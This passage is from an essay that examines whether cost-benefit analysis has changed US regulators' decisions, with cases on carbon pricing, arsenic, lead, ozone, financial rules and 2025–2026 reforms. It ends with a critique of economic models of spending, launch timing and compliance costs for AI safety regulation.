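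Experiments give some support to this worry. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) told 5,780 people about facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of how uncertain they were. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers expressed it in words rather than as a numerical range. An analyst could therefore report a wide range for the laboratory rule without losing much credibility, whether the range was honestly estimated or made up.

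## Has cost-benefit analysis ever changed what regulators believed?

Experiments can show how analysts' prior beliefs bias their estimates, but we need the history of real rules to learn whether an estimate has ever changed a regulator's mind. American agencies have had to weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules since 1981. In some cases, the estimated total changed with the politics of the administration in office. In a few, an administration studied the figures and did the opposite of what it had planned.

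### The price of a tonne of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Agencies multiply it by the tonnes a rule would prevent to get the rule's climate benefit. In 2006 the US highway safety agency set fuel economy standards without putting a money value on carbon, and in 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the omission was arbitrary. Agencies then took their own values from academic studies, ranging from $0 to $159 a tonne, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. In 2009 the Obama administration set up a working group to agree on a common set of values, and each administration since has changed them.

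| Period | Damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 | Whose losses count | Discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obama (2016 update) | $50 | The world's | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $7 | The United States' | 3% |
| Biden, interim (2021) | $51 | The world's | 3% |
| Biden, EPA (2023) | $190 | The world's | 2% |
| Trump, since 2025 | No official figure | – | – |

The first two figures are in 2018 dollars and the next two in 2020 dollars, but the difference is small. The interim figure comes from Scientific American's *Cost of Carbon Pollution Pegged at $51 a Ton* and the 2023 figure from the Cost of Carbon Project's *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*. The first Trump administration also used a 7% rate, which lowered the value to about $1. A rule that costs $30 for every tonne it prevents would have passed under Obama, failed under Trump and passed again under Biden.

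The first Trump administration estimated the social cost of carbon with the same three economic models as Obama's working group. According to GAO, the administration changed only two assumptions, counting only damage within the United States and raising the discount rates. Fraas, Graham and colleagues (2023) found in *Seven Recommendations for Pricing Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that counting worldwide losses rather than only domestic ones multiplies the estimate by 7.3, and that lowering the discount rate from 2.5% to 1.5% multiplies it by 2.8. By comparison, the EPA's 2023 method used three rival damage functions, the equations that turn warming into economic loss, and the highest result was only 9% to 19% above the lowest.

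The two powerful inputs to the social cost of carbon are mostly value judgements. A president who gives no weight to losses in Bangladesh is making a value judgement that no discovery about the climate could correct. The figure therefore does reflect what the people who calculate it already thought, but much of that is their view of who matters and when, rather than a prior belief about the size of the danger.

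Research has moved the figure too. In 2013, with the same president and the same discount rate, newer versions of the three models raised the central estimate for 2010 emissions from $21 to $33. A larger revision came ten years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) gives the working group's 2021 estimate for emissions in 2030 as $89 at a 2.5% rate. The EPA's 2023 estimate for the same year at the same starting rate was $140, and lowering the rate to 2% took it to $230. So the new science and methods raised the figure by 57%, and half a percentage point of discounting raised it by a further 64%. (Part of the first increase also came from discounting, because the EPA let its rates decline over time.)

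Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, thinks the problem goes well beyond two inputs. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis." In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015), he added that a modeller can use them to get "almost any result one desires" and so make a personal opinion look scientific. His main example compares Nordhaus's estimate of $11 a tonne with the more than $200 implied by the policies that the British economist Nicholas Stern recommended. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the gap to their discount rates. He argues that anyone who has settled on a rate hardly needs the model. The working group claimed only that all its members could accept its own 3% rate, not that the rate was correct.

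Pindyck is harsher about the damage functions, because nobody has observed what happens to an economy in the decades after 5°C of warming. In Nordhaus's equation, losses grow roughly with the square of the warming, but another modeller might use the cube. If both versions put the loss at 3% of output for 3°C of warming, the first gives a loss of 11% at 6°C and the second 20%, and no data can show which is closer to the truth. Some modellers run their models thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs to reflect the uncertainty, but Pindyck replies that they have to invent the distributions they draw from. The EPA's three damage functions may therefore agree closely and all be wrong about extreme warming.

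He would replace the models with a short calculation from expert opinion. In his example, experts give a 20% chance that climate change will have cut output by 10% in fifty years, a 10% chance of a 30% cut and a 5% chance of a 50% cut. The expected loss is 7.5% of output. Suppose world output stays at $100 trillion, the loss is permanent once it starts, and avoiding it means cutting emissions by a trillion tonnes in total. At a 3% discount rate, the loss is worth $57 trillion today, or $57 a tonne. At 5% it is $13 a tonne, and at 1.5% it is $238.

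Pindyck's method is about as sensitive to the discount rate as the models he criticises, which he accepts, and doubling the experts' probabilities doubles the answer. Its advantage is that a reader can see these effects in a minute. Defenders of the large models say that experts have a model in their heads anyway and that it is better to write it down. Pindyck in effect agrees, since he writes one down himself, but he thinks it should be shorter.

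### Arsenic in drinking water

In January 2001, shortly before Clinton left office, the EPA issued a rule cutting the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water by 80%. High doses of arsenic cause cancer, but the best evidence came from Taiwanese villagers whose wells contained far more of it than American tap water does. The risk was neither catastrophic nor centuries away, but analysts still had to guess how quickly it falls as the dose falls. Low doses would still kill some people if the risk falls in proportion to the dose, but might kill nobody if there is a safe level.

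Sunstein (2002), in *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, found that under reasonable assumptions the EPA's arsenic rule could save anywhere from 0 to 112 lives, with benefits worth between nothing and $560 million. According to the Cato Institute, the EPA itself estimated about $170 million a year in benefits and $200 million in costs. The agency issued the rule anyway, arguing that benefits it could not quantify would cover the $30 million gap. *EPA's Arsenic Rule*, a rival analysis, put the annual net loss at about $190 million.

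The cost lies well inside Sunstein's range, so supporters and opponents could each find defensible assumptions that gave the answer they wanted. The EPA's appeal to unquantified benefits is also what the objection predicts of an agency that has already made up its mind. The analysis was still useful because it limited how large a benefit anyone could defend. Someone who believed that the rule would save thousands of lives a year would have had to abandon that belief.

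George W. Bush's administration suspended the rule in March 2001 and asked the National Academy of Sciences to reassess the health effects. That September the academy reported that the cancer risks were higher than the EPA had assumed, and in October the administration adopted the Clinton limit unchanged. The reversal followed new evidence, but the suspension had also been very unpopular, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

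### Financial rules

The most important harm in finance is a banking crisis, and crises are rare and differ from one another. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), John Coates, a Harvard law professor, tested cost-benefit analysis on six financial rules, including the audit requirements that followed the Enron scandal, the Volcker Rule against banks trading on their own account, and the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold. He concluded that nobody could produce precise and reliable figures for any of the six, and that analysts could only "guesstimate."

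In 2010 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, estimated that a country has a banking crisis about once every 20 to 25 years. Its estimate of what a crisis costs depended on how long the damage lasts. The cost was 19% of a year's output if the economy recovers fully and 158% if some output is lost for good, and the median of the studies it reviewed was 63%. A rule that cuts the yearly chance of a crisis by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.19%, 0.63% or 1.58% of output a year. Economists still disagree about whether crises do permanent damage, and the estimated benefit varies by a factor of eight depending on the answer. That range assumes the rule really would cut the chance by a percentage point.

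Coates objected to laws and courts that force regulators to put numbers on costs and benefits, because he expected the numbers to camouflage choices that officials were making on other grounds. He did not object to thinking about costs and benefits.

The law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl replied that critics had once said the same about environmental rules. Methods for valuing clean air were crude in the 1970s but improved because agencies had to produce estimates that others attacked. Posner and Weyl thought finance should be easier, since its gains and losses are already in money and its markets generate huge amounts of data. They also suggested that regulators agree on a standard cost for a financial crisis, much as regulators have for a statistical life.

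The comparison with environmental rules is fair evidence that quantification can work, but it is weaker evidence that it can work for banking crises. Economists can value a statistical life from the choices of millions of workers, whereas the Basel Committee had a few dozen crises to study. Banks also change their behaviour in response to each new rule, so the next crisis may have little in common with past ones, and more trading data will not fix that. A standard estimate of the cost of a crisis would at least stop regulators from choosing a new figure to suit each rule, even if the standard turned out to be wrong.

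### Two reversals under Reagan

The best-known case against the objection is lead in petrol. Ronald Reagan took office promising to cut regulation, and in 1981 his task force on regulatory relief listed the limits on lead among the rules to reconsider. In 1985 his EPA cut the permitted amount by more than 90%, from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1.

The agency's analysts had unusually good data. A national health survey had measured lead in the blood of about 10,000 Americans between 1976 and 1980. Average levels fell by more than a third during the survey, closely following the fall in the use of leaded petrol. The analysts could use this to estimate how much a further cut would lower children's blood lead. They also had a detailed model of how refineries would make up the lost octane, which they could use to estimate the cost.

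The analysts put the rule's cost for 1986 at about $600 million and its benefits at $7.8 billion. Most of the benefits, $5.9 billion, came from lower blood pressure in adults, and so fewer heart attacks and strokes. The studies behind that figure were very new, and the EPA did not base its decision on them. Without them the benefits were still $1.9 billion, about three times the cost. Roughly half of this was savings on car maintenance, because lead corrodes exhausts and fouls spark plugs. Another $600 million came from avoided spending on medical care and extra schooling for children with too much lead in their blood. This was a low estimate of the benefit to children, because the analysts did not try to value what the children themselves lost. An opponent could therefore accept only that estimate, reject the blood pressure figure entirely, and still find that the benefits exceeded the cost.

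The second reversal concerned a harm that lay mostly in the future. In 1987, while governments were negotiating the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, several of Reagan's officials opposed strict controls. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in his book *Ozone Diplomacy* that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers was a turning point. The council concluded that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, despite the scientific uncertainty. The EPA estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and yield about $3.6 trillion in benefits, from deaths avoided as late as 2165.

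Forecasts that reach so far ahead are as speculative as many of those about AI, but the answer would have been the same even if the estimated benefits had been a hundred times too high. However, other developments also favored that answer. American manufacturers had come to support an international agreement, partly because they expected to sell the substitutes, and scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985.

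Reagan's officials did not always follow cost-benefit analysis. Economists in the Carter White House had opposed a rule limiting cotton dust in textile mills because its costs exceeded its benefits, and under Reagan the workplace safety agency commissioned a new study. According to a Cato Institute article by Thomas Kniesner and Kip Viscusi, who estimated the benefits for the study, the results clearly favoured relaxing the rule, as the administration had hoped. But the more advanced firms had already paid for the equipment and did not want their competitors to escape the expense, and their opposition stopped the change.

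### When judges read the figures

Agencies have also lost rules they wanted because of cost-benefit analysis, usually in court. In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, under a law that required it to weigh costs. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. The judges objected, among other things, that banning three kinds of product would cost $200 million to $300 million and save about seven lives over thirteen years. The EPA did not issue another asbestos ban until 2024, after Congress had rewritten the law. In 2011 a different appeals court struck down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that would have made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors, because the court found the commission's economic analysis inadequate.

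These rulings show that cost-benefit analysis can constrain an agency, but not that it changes what officials believe. The EPA's officials still thought asbestos was worth banning. The EPA's 2012 rule on mercury from power stations is a clearer example. According to Masur and Posner (2016), the agency estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, against about $5 million in benefits from reducing mercury itself. The $5 million covered only harm to children whose mothers had eaten contaminated fish while pregnant. The equipment used to control mercury would also remove fine particles, and when the EPA included the benefits of removing them, its estimate of total benefits rose to between $37 billion and $90 billion.

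In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate at all. Masur and Posner think the lopsided ratio of costs to benefits strongly influenced the justices. The EPA then considered cost and reached the same decision as before. In 2020, under Trump, it reversed that decision by reading the law so that the benefits of reducing fine particles hardly counted. The agency had changed which benefits it included, while the emissions and their effects on people's lungs stayed the same.

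Masur and Posner (2021), in *Chevronizing Around Cost-Benefit Analysis*, see this as a pattern. The first Trump administration wanted to repeal rules for which Obama's agencies had published plausible analyses, and those analyses made repeal harder to justify. Rather than say openly that it had different priorities, the administration sometimes offered analyses that Masur and Posner consider implausible, and sometimes argued that the law left it no choice. It would have needed neither approach if analysis merely confirmed what each administration believed, because new officials could have just entered new numbers. They did that for carbon, but the evidence on fine particles gave them much less room to do it.

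### Comparing predictions with results

An agency's estimates are worth learning from only if they are reasonably accurate, and researchers can sometimes check them after a rule takes effect. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (2000), Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson compared predicted and actual costs for 28 rules, mostly environmental or workplace ones. Predicted total costs were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3.

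The EPA and the workplace safety agency underestimated the cost per unit of pollution or hazard removed about as often as they overestimated it. Their estimates of total cost were too high largely because the rules achieved less than planned. Often firms did not fully comply or had already begun to clean up. In those cases the agency had probably overestimated the benefits as well. But under rules that gave firms a financial incentive and let them choose their own methods, unit costs were consistently lower than predicted, because firms found cheaper methods than the analysts knew about.

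In 2005 the Office of Management and Budget reviewed 47 cases and concluded that agencies tended to overstate the ratio of benefits to costs. Their estimates were too high in 22 cases, too low in 14 and about right in 11. Harrington re-examined the question the following year with 61 rules and found no overall bias in the ratio. Researchers seldom go back to check a rule, and the rules they choose are not a random sample, so neither result is strong evidence about regulation as a whole. Both are still evidence against the idea that agencies routinely invent the numbers they need, because an agency trying to get its rules through would not overestimate their costs.

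The White House now argues that agencies make the opposite mistake. Its 2026 chapter *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* relies on work by the economist Casey Mulligan. Mulligan estimates that four major regulators, including the health and labour departments, missed another $16 of costs for every dollar they reported. Other agencies reported about 59% of their costs. The main reason given is that agencies often count paperwork hours and leave out wider economic effects.

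Regulators do sometimes underestimate costs. In one of Coates's six cases, the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that the post-Enron rules on internal controls would cost each company $91,000 a year, excluding extra auditor fees. A 2005 survey of mostly large companies found an average first-year cost of over $4 million. Harrington and his colleagues studied different agencies and counted only direct compliance costs, so their results and Mulligan's could both be right.

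But the White House's total is much less reliable than a comparison with results. Agencies reported $1.8 trillion in costs for the Biden administration's rules. The White House raises this to $5.02 trillion by applying Mulligan's ratio of true to reported costs, so about $3.2 trillion depends on that ratio. One of its estimates of the effect on economic growth also assumes that the rules have no market benefits, which it concedes in a footnote is "surely violated in practice." The study of 28 rules shows how researchers could check such figures.

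None of these comparisons tests a probability like *p*. Researchers can count the scrubbers that power stations installed and find out what the stations paid for them, but they cannot count the pandemics that the laboratory rule prevents.

### Regulatory review since 2025

The second Trump administration has kept Clinton's order, which requires benefits to justify costs, but has made it matter much less. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) requires an agency that proposes a new rule to identify at least ten to repeal, and the combined cost of its new rules and repeals must be well below zero. Benefits don't count in this test. An agency that wanted the laboratory rule would have to find ten rules to repeal and more than $2 billion a year in savings, whether *p* was 1% or 0.01%.

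The administration's withdrawal of the revised Circular A-4 restored the higher discount rates and the focus on effects within the United States. The October 2025 memo that lets agencies leave some benefits of deregulation unquantified also shortened White House review. Stuart Shapiro, the former White House reviewer, writes in The Regulatory Review that officials now have 28 days instead of 90 to examine a repeal, and 14 days if the agency considers the old rule unlawful. He doubts they can examine the economics of anything in that time.

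In other changes, officials have cited uncertainty as a reason not to calculate. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Jeffrey Clark (2025), then acting head of the office that reviews rules, told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gases unless the law plainly requires it. He listed eight uncertainties, from future population growth to whether human emissions are changing the climate at all, and wrote that they were "too great" and that the figures would mislead the public. Lisa Friedman reported that the economist Michael Greenstone, an early champion of the social cost of carbon, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

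Some of Clark's complaints resemble Pindyck's, but Pindyck drew a very different conclusion. He thought the chance of a catastrophe was the main reason for strict limits on emissions, and he wanted a cruder estimate of it. An agency that leaves carbon out of its total in effect estimates the damage at $0 a tonne. The first Trump administration did not defend that estimate, even when it counted only American losses and discounted them at 7%.

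In January 2026 the EPA applied the same reasoning to air pollution when it published a rule on gas turbine emissions that put no money value on the health effects. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the agency is ending a long-standing practice and will count only the costs to industry. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, explain that the rule describes the health effects in words. The EPA said the monetary estimates were too uncertain, and that it would review its methods and have experts check them before using such estimates again. Its scientific advisers had previously supported those methods.

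Uncertainty is a poor reason to drop the benefit in this case. Legal Planet's *Trump versus Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) points out that scientists understand the harm from these pollutants better than almost any other environmental effect. The twelve experts the EPA interviewed had, if anything, pointed to larger benefits. If an agency drops its best-measured benefit because the measurement is imperfect, but keeps counting costs that are also imperfect, its choice of method determines its conclusion.

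A month later the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It announced savings of over $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, found that the EPA's own analysis of the repeal also included almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mainly for fuel, repairs and insurance. The costs therefore exceeded the savings even before counting any effects on climate or health.

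The analysis also included alternative estimates in which the repeal's benefits exceeded its costs. If oil prices turn out lower than official projections, the net benefit is $250 billion. If the analyst counts only the first two and a half years of a new car's fuel costs, on the ground that buyers pay little attention to later savings, it is almost $800 billion. Both assumptions are debatable, and an official could have used either one in the main estimate to report a gain. The EPA kept the unfavourable total as its main estimate. The administration then defended the repeal on legal grounds and went ahead.

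This is awkward for both sides of the argument about cost-benefit analysis. The analysts did not simply confirm what their superiors believed, but their findings did not change the decision. Outside economists have since added what the EPA left out. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November 2026, covers the vehicle repeal and a similar one for power stations that September. It estimates that the repeals will cause 95,000 early deaths between 2032 and 2050, and that the lost benefits will be more than five times as large as the savings. Health accounts for about $780 billion of the loss. Most of the rest is climate damage, and the estimate of that damage again depends on the discount rate.

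### Data, margins and politics

Stories in which an analysis changed minds usually come from people who took part. Benedick negotiated the ozone treaty, and Albert Nichols, who wrote the standard history of the lead decision, had worked on the analysis. They knew firsthand what happened, but they also had reason to think their work mattered. Wider reviews are less encouraging. In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock found little evidence of a substantial effect. Shapiro writes that when analysis conflicted with a president's preferences, the preferences "almost always won out."

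Good data helped with lead but did not protect the estimates for fine particles in 2026. The ozone forecasts influenced the decision even though they ran to 2165. In both Reagan reversals, benefits exceeded costs by so much that no reasonable change to a disputed input could have closed the gap. Benefits were 13 times the cost for lead, or 3 times without the newest studies, and 170 times the cost for ozone. For arsenic, benefits were slightly below the cost, and officials relied on what they already believed.

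Whether officials had to heed a cost-benefit analysis depended on politics. By 1985 the EPA had new leaders, brought in after a scandal over its enforcement of pollution laws, and they needed to show that they took health seriously. Reagan's advisers were divided over ozone, so a study could influence the decision, but the officials who repealed the vehicle standards in 2026 were not divided. A wide margin between costs and benefits seems to persuade people who are undecided or who have publicly promised to accept the result, and it can embarrass the rest in court.

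The laboratory rule has no such margin, because its result depends on *p*. Ozone depletion is the closest precedent, since most of the people it would harm had not been born, but scientists had measured the main steps leading to that harm. They had recorded the ozone thinning, and skin cancer was already more common in sunnier places, so analysts could estimate the effect of more ultraviolet light. They have no evidence as good for the step from an infected laboratory worker to a pandemic.

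## What do calculations about AI regulation depend on?

Several writers have calculated how much a society should spend to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, how long it should wait before launching more powerful systems, and what safety rules would cost the companies that must follow them. Their answers depend mostly on the inputs with the least evidence behind them. Nobody has data on AI catastrophes comparable to the blood samples from about 10,000 people that officials had when they cut the lead in petrol.

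### How much to spend on reducing the risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), starts from the value of a statistical life. US agencies set this at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive within twenty years, people should be willing to give up at least 5% of GDP every year to remove it. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity. He concedes there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

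This rough calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk. In Jones's full model it removes only part. People decide what share of their income to give up for ten years to reduce a single danger of extinction at the end of that time. In the laboratory example, *e* was the share of the risk that the rule removes. In Jones's model it becomes

*e* = *a* × [1 − (1 − *k*)^*G*],

where *a* is the share of the risk that money can remove at all, *k* is the fraction of that share removed by spending one year's GDP, and *G* is total spending in years of GDP. Jones sets the risk at 1% and both *a* and *k* at 0.5. Spending one year's GDP then removes a quarter of the risk, and spending a second year's removes another eighth.

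On these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the risk or the value of life lowers the answer to 8.3%. Lowering *k* to 0.2 gives 7.2%, and lowering *a* to 0.2 gives 5.9%. If people also care about one future generation as large as their own, the answer rises to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The average answer was 8.1% of GDP. The answer was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year.

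The value of life has the most data behind it, though economists estimate it from risks much smaller than 1%. Jones partly allows for this by assuming that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The 1% risk is a judgement, and he set it below the median answers of 5% and 10% in a survey of AI researchers. Other judgements give very different results. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the decades, comes to about 0.4% per decade for the AI experts and 0.05% for the superforecasters. Under Jones's equation, the experts' figure justifies spending about 5% of GDP, and the superforecasters' figure justifies spending nothing.

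There are no data for *a* and *k*. In the simulations, Jones treats all values between 0 and about 1 as equally likely for each, so on average money can remove half of the risk. That average is an untested assumption about how well safety work succeeds.

The published percentages are also too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values an average remaining life, counted from the end of the ten years, at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.4 years. The cost is almost four times the benefit. This happens because the equation in the March 2025 version counts the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

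Under the central assumptions, the best amount to spend is nothing when the cost covers all ten years, because even the first dollar prevents only about 42 cents' worth of expected deaths. Spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, which is far above the median forecast of either group in the tournament.

Spending on AI safety may still be worthwhile. Jones sets *k* by asking what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and under his formula the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth. He also gives a rougher formula in which every 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. With all ten years of cost included, that formula supports spending about 0.18% of GDP, or $50 billion, a year. The two answers differ because the first dollars spent do far more good under the second formula. Choosing between them requires knowing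 what the first few billion dollars of safety work achieve, which is a narrower question than the probability of extinction and might be easier to study.

### How long to wait when delay costs lives

Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He counts the deaths it might prevent as well as those it might cause. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could cure ageing and disease. He considers only the interests of people already alive.

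In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. The second figure is how long people would live on average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

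Governments and companies can also launch later, after more safety research. Bostrom assumes that such research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage of its current level each year. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a safe launch by more than enough to make up for the people who die before the launch. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports the best waiting time for many combinations of assumptions, including these:

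| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, not falling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | Never launch |
| Discounting, and life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years | Launch now | Launch now |
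| Both, and extra years worth less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | Launch now |

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching immediately is best without discounting, but with discounting it is best to wait 29 years. If the quality of life after the launch is then doubled, launching immediately is best again, though neither change affects how dangerous AI is. Even after waiting until the best date, someone who starts with a 50% risk falling by 10% a year still accepts a 21% chance of killing everyone, on the assumptions in the last row.

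Bostrom represents 40 remaining years of life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, a less visible assumption that strongly favours haste. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year, because most people are young enough to survive the next few decades. Using 0.76% in the basic model lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still many times longer than eight months.

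Leaving out future people has a similar effect. Suppose people now alive care equally about one future generation of the same size, whose members would also live 1,400 years but will exist only if the launch succeeds. The eight-month wait then becomes about seven years, even with the 2.5% death rate. Caring about many future generations would lengthen it further.

Bostrom's best-known recommendation is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely. He reasons that researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. In his main version, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, at 25% for another year, and more slowly after that. He calculates the best pause for eight scenarios and seven levels of risk. In 12 of the 56 cases, it is best not to pause. In 32 of the other 44, the best pause ends exactly when one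 of the assumed phases of research ends, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. The recommended pause therefore mostly reflects how long Bostrom expects the productive research to last. Another version, in which the launch date depends on the results of safety tests, relies less on knowing the risk in advance.

Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire, such as moving research to less careful countries. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would still quote it as a general argument for speed. That worry is reasonable, because readers could easily remember the 97% figure but forget that the analysis considers only people now alive. The paper does establish that delay causes harm, which an analyst of a rule that slows AI should count if they expect AI to save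 lives.

### What safety rules cost

Most proposed rules would not take up a tenth of GDP or delay superintelligence by years. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander looked at the bills Americans were debating, chiefly California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require the largest AI companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their systems could help someone attack infrastructure or build biological weapons, and report dangerous results to the government.

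Alexander bases his figure for the cost of testing on METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI systems, which he estimates spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. He allows $25 million for a company because it pays higher salaries. Training a next-generation system might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs as an overall figure. Alexander expects the next round of rules to add perhaps another 1%.

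He was answering the claim that regulation would let China overtake the United States. If American companies can train systems ten times as large as China's, a 2% increase in costs would reduce that advantage to about 9.8 times. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two times, so he considers export policy far more important. He also thinks safety rules might help the American side, for example by making companies guard their systems against spies. Wilson (2024) had made the same point about the low cost of testing a year earlier, in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*.

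The blogger Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, agrees with most of these points but rejects the conclusion. He argues that safety work slows down everyone who has to coordinate with the people doing it. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. He adds that talented young researchers may avoid companies with heavy compliance work, and that regulators tend to expand existing rules, as they did in finance after 2008.

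Alexander's 1% already includes friction, since it is ten times his estimate of the direct cost. He and Krishnan disagree about whether ten times is enough, and neither has measured the friction. Krishnan doesn't say how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, and he accepts that it probably gains more from them than it loses. Alexander bases his figure on conversations with an unstated number of people.

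Delay matters much more than money in this calculation. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 1% increase in training costs shortens the lead by two or three days. A rule that delayed each new system by a month would shorten it as much as a 10% to 20% increase in costs. Alexander's estimate is about right if companies can run the tests while they do other work, but it could be too low by a factor of ten or more if engineers have to stop and wait for approval.

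Krishnan also argues that Alexander's conclusion holds only in some possible futures. He lists five uncertainties: how suddenly AI improves, how hard it is to make it safe, how many companies lead the field, how much rules slow them, and how soon China catches up. With four possible answers to each, there are 1,024 combinations. He asked the AI model Claude to assign probabilities to them, and warns that the result may not be accurate. The exercise identifies what Alexander has to assume, but it can't show how likely he is to be right, because Claude chose the probabilities. Even a short delay could be decisive if AI soon begins to improve itself and China is close behind, but the same delay hardly matters if progress is gradual and the United States keeps a large lead in computing power.

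Krishnan concludes that people should argue about particular rules instead of regulation in general. Alexander also distinguishes between rules. He thinks Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by algorithms, which covers schools, hospitals and small businesses that use AI, could do far more economic damage than a testing rule for a handful of very large companies.

### Whether the rules would work

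A cheap rule is still a waste if it doesn't reduce the risk. Alexander writes that halving the chance of a near-term catastrophe would probably be worth 1% of training costs. Few people would disagree, but the halving is hypothetical. It has the same role in the calculation as *e* in the laboratory example, and there is even less evidence for it.

The most systematic attempt to ask experts is a RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), which surveyed 24 American experts on AI technology and policy in three rounds in January and February 2025. They assessed 11 kinds of measure that might lead companies to reduce the probability of a catastrophe. They were not very optimistic about most of the measures, and became more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds. They rated incentives to find and disclose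 risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI as the least promising.

The experts were judging whether measures were desirable and feasible, so their ratings don't show that strict rules fail, though opponents of regulation could cite them that way. A strict rule can score badly because Congress is unlikely to pass it, even if it would work well once passed. The experts did think federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. An analyst can't get a value for *e* from such ratings, and 24 people are too few to represent the field. The study is better evidence of what informed people thought was achievable in early 2025.

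### How the White House and the courts would treat an AI rule

The federal requirement to compare costs with benefits applies to rules that agencies write, not to state laws such as SB 53 or to what Congress writes into a statute. If Congress required companies to wait 60 days before using a new AI system in research, no agency would have to show that 60 days was worth the cost. If Congress instead told an agency to choose the length of the wait, Clinton's order would require a formal analysis, because delaying the leading AI companies would almost certainly affect the economy by more than $100 million a year.

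The agency would have to count AI's lost or delayed benefits as costs of the rule. These would include medical discoveries delayed by the wait and lost revenue, both of which would be speculative. The rule's benefit would be a lower probability of catastrophe. An agency that wanted the rule could choose figures that favoured it, and White House reviewers who opposed the rule could ask for different ones. The record on carbon suggests that the president's view would usually decide which figures the agency used.

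Even perfect evidence that the rule would prevent a catastrophe would not help the agency meet the 2025 requirement to repeal ten rules for each new one.

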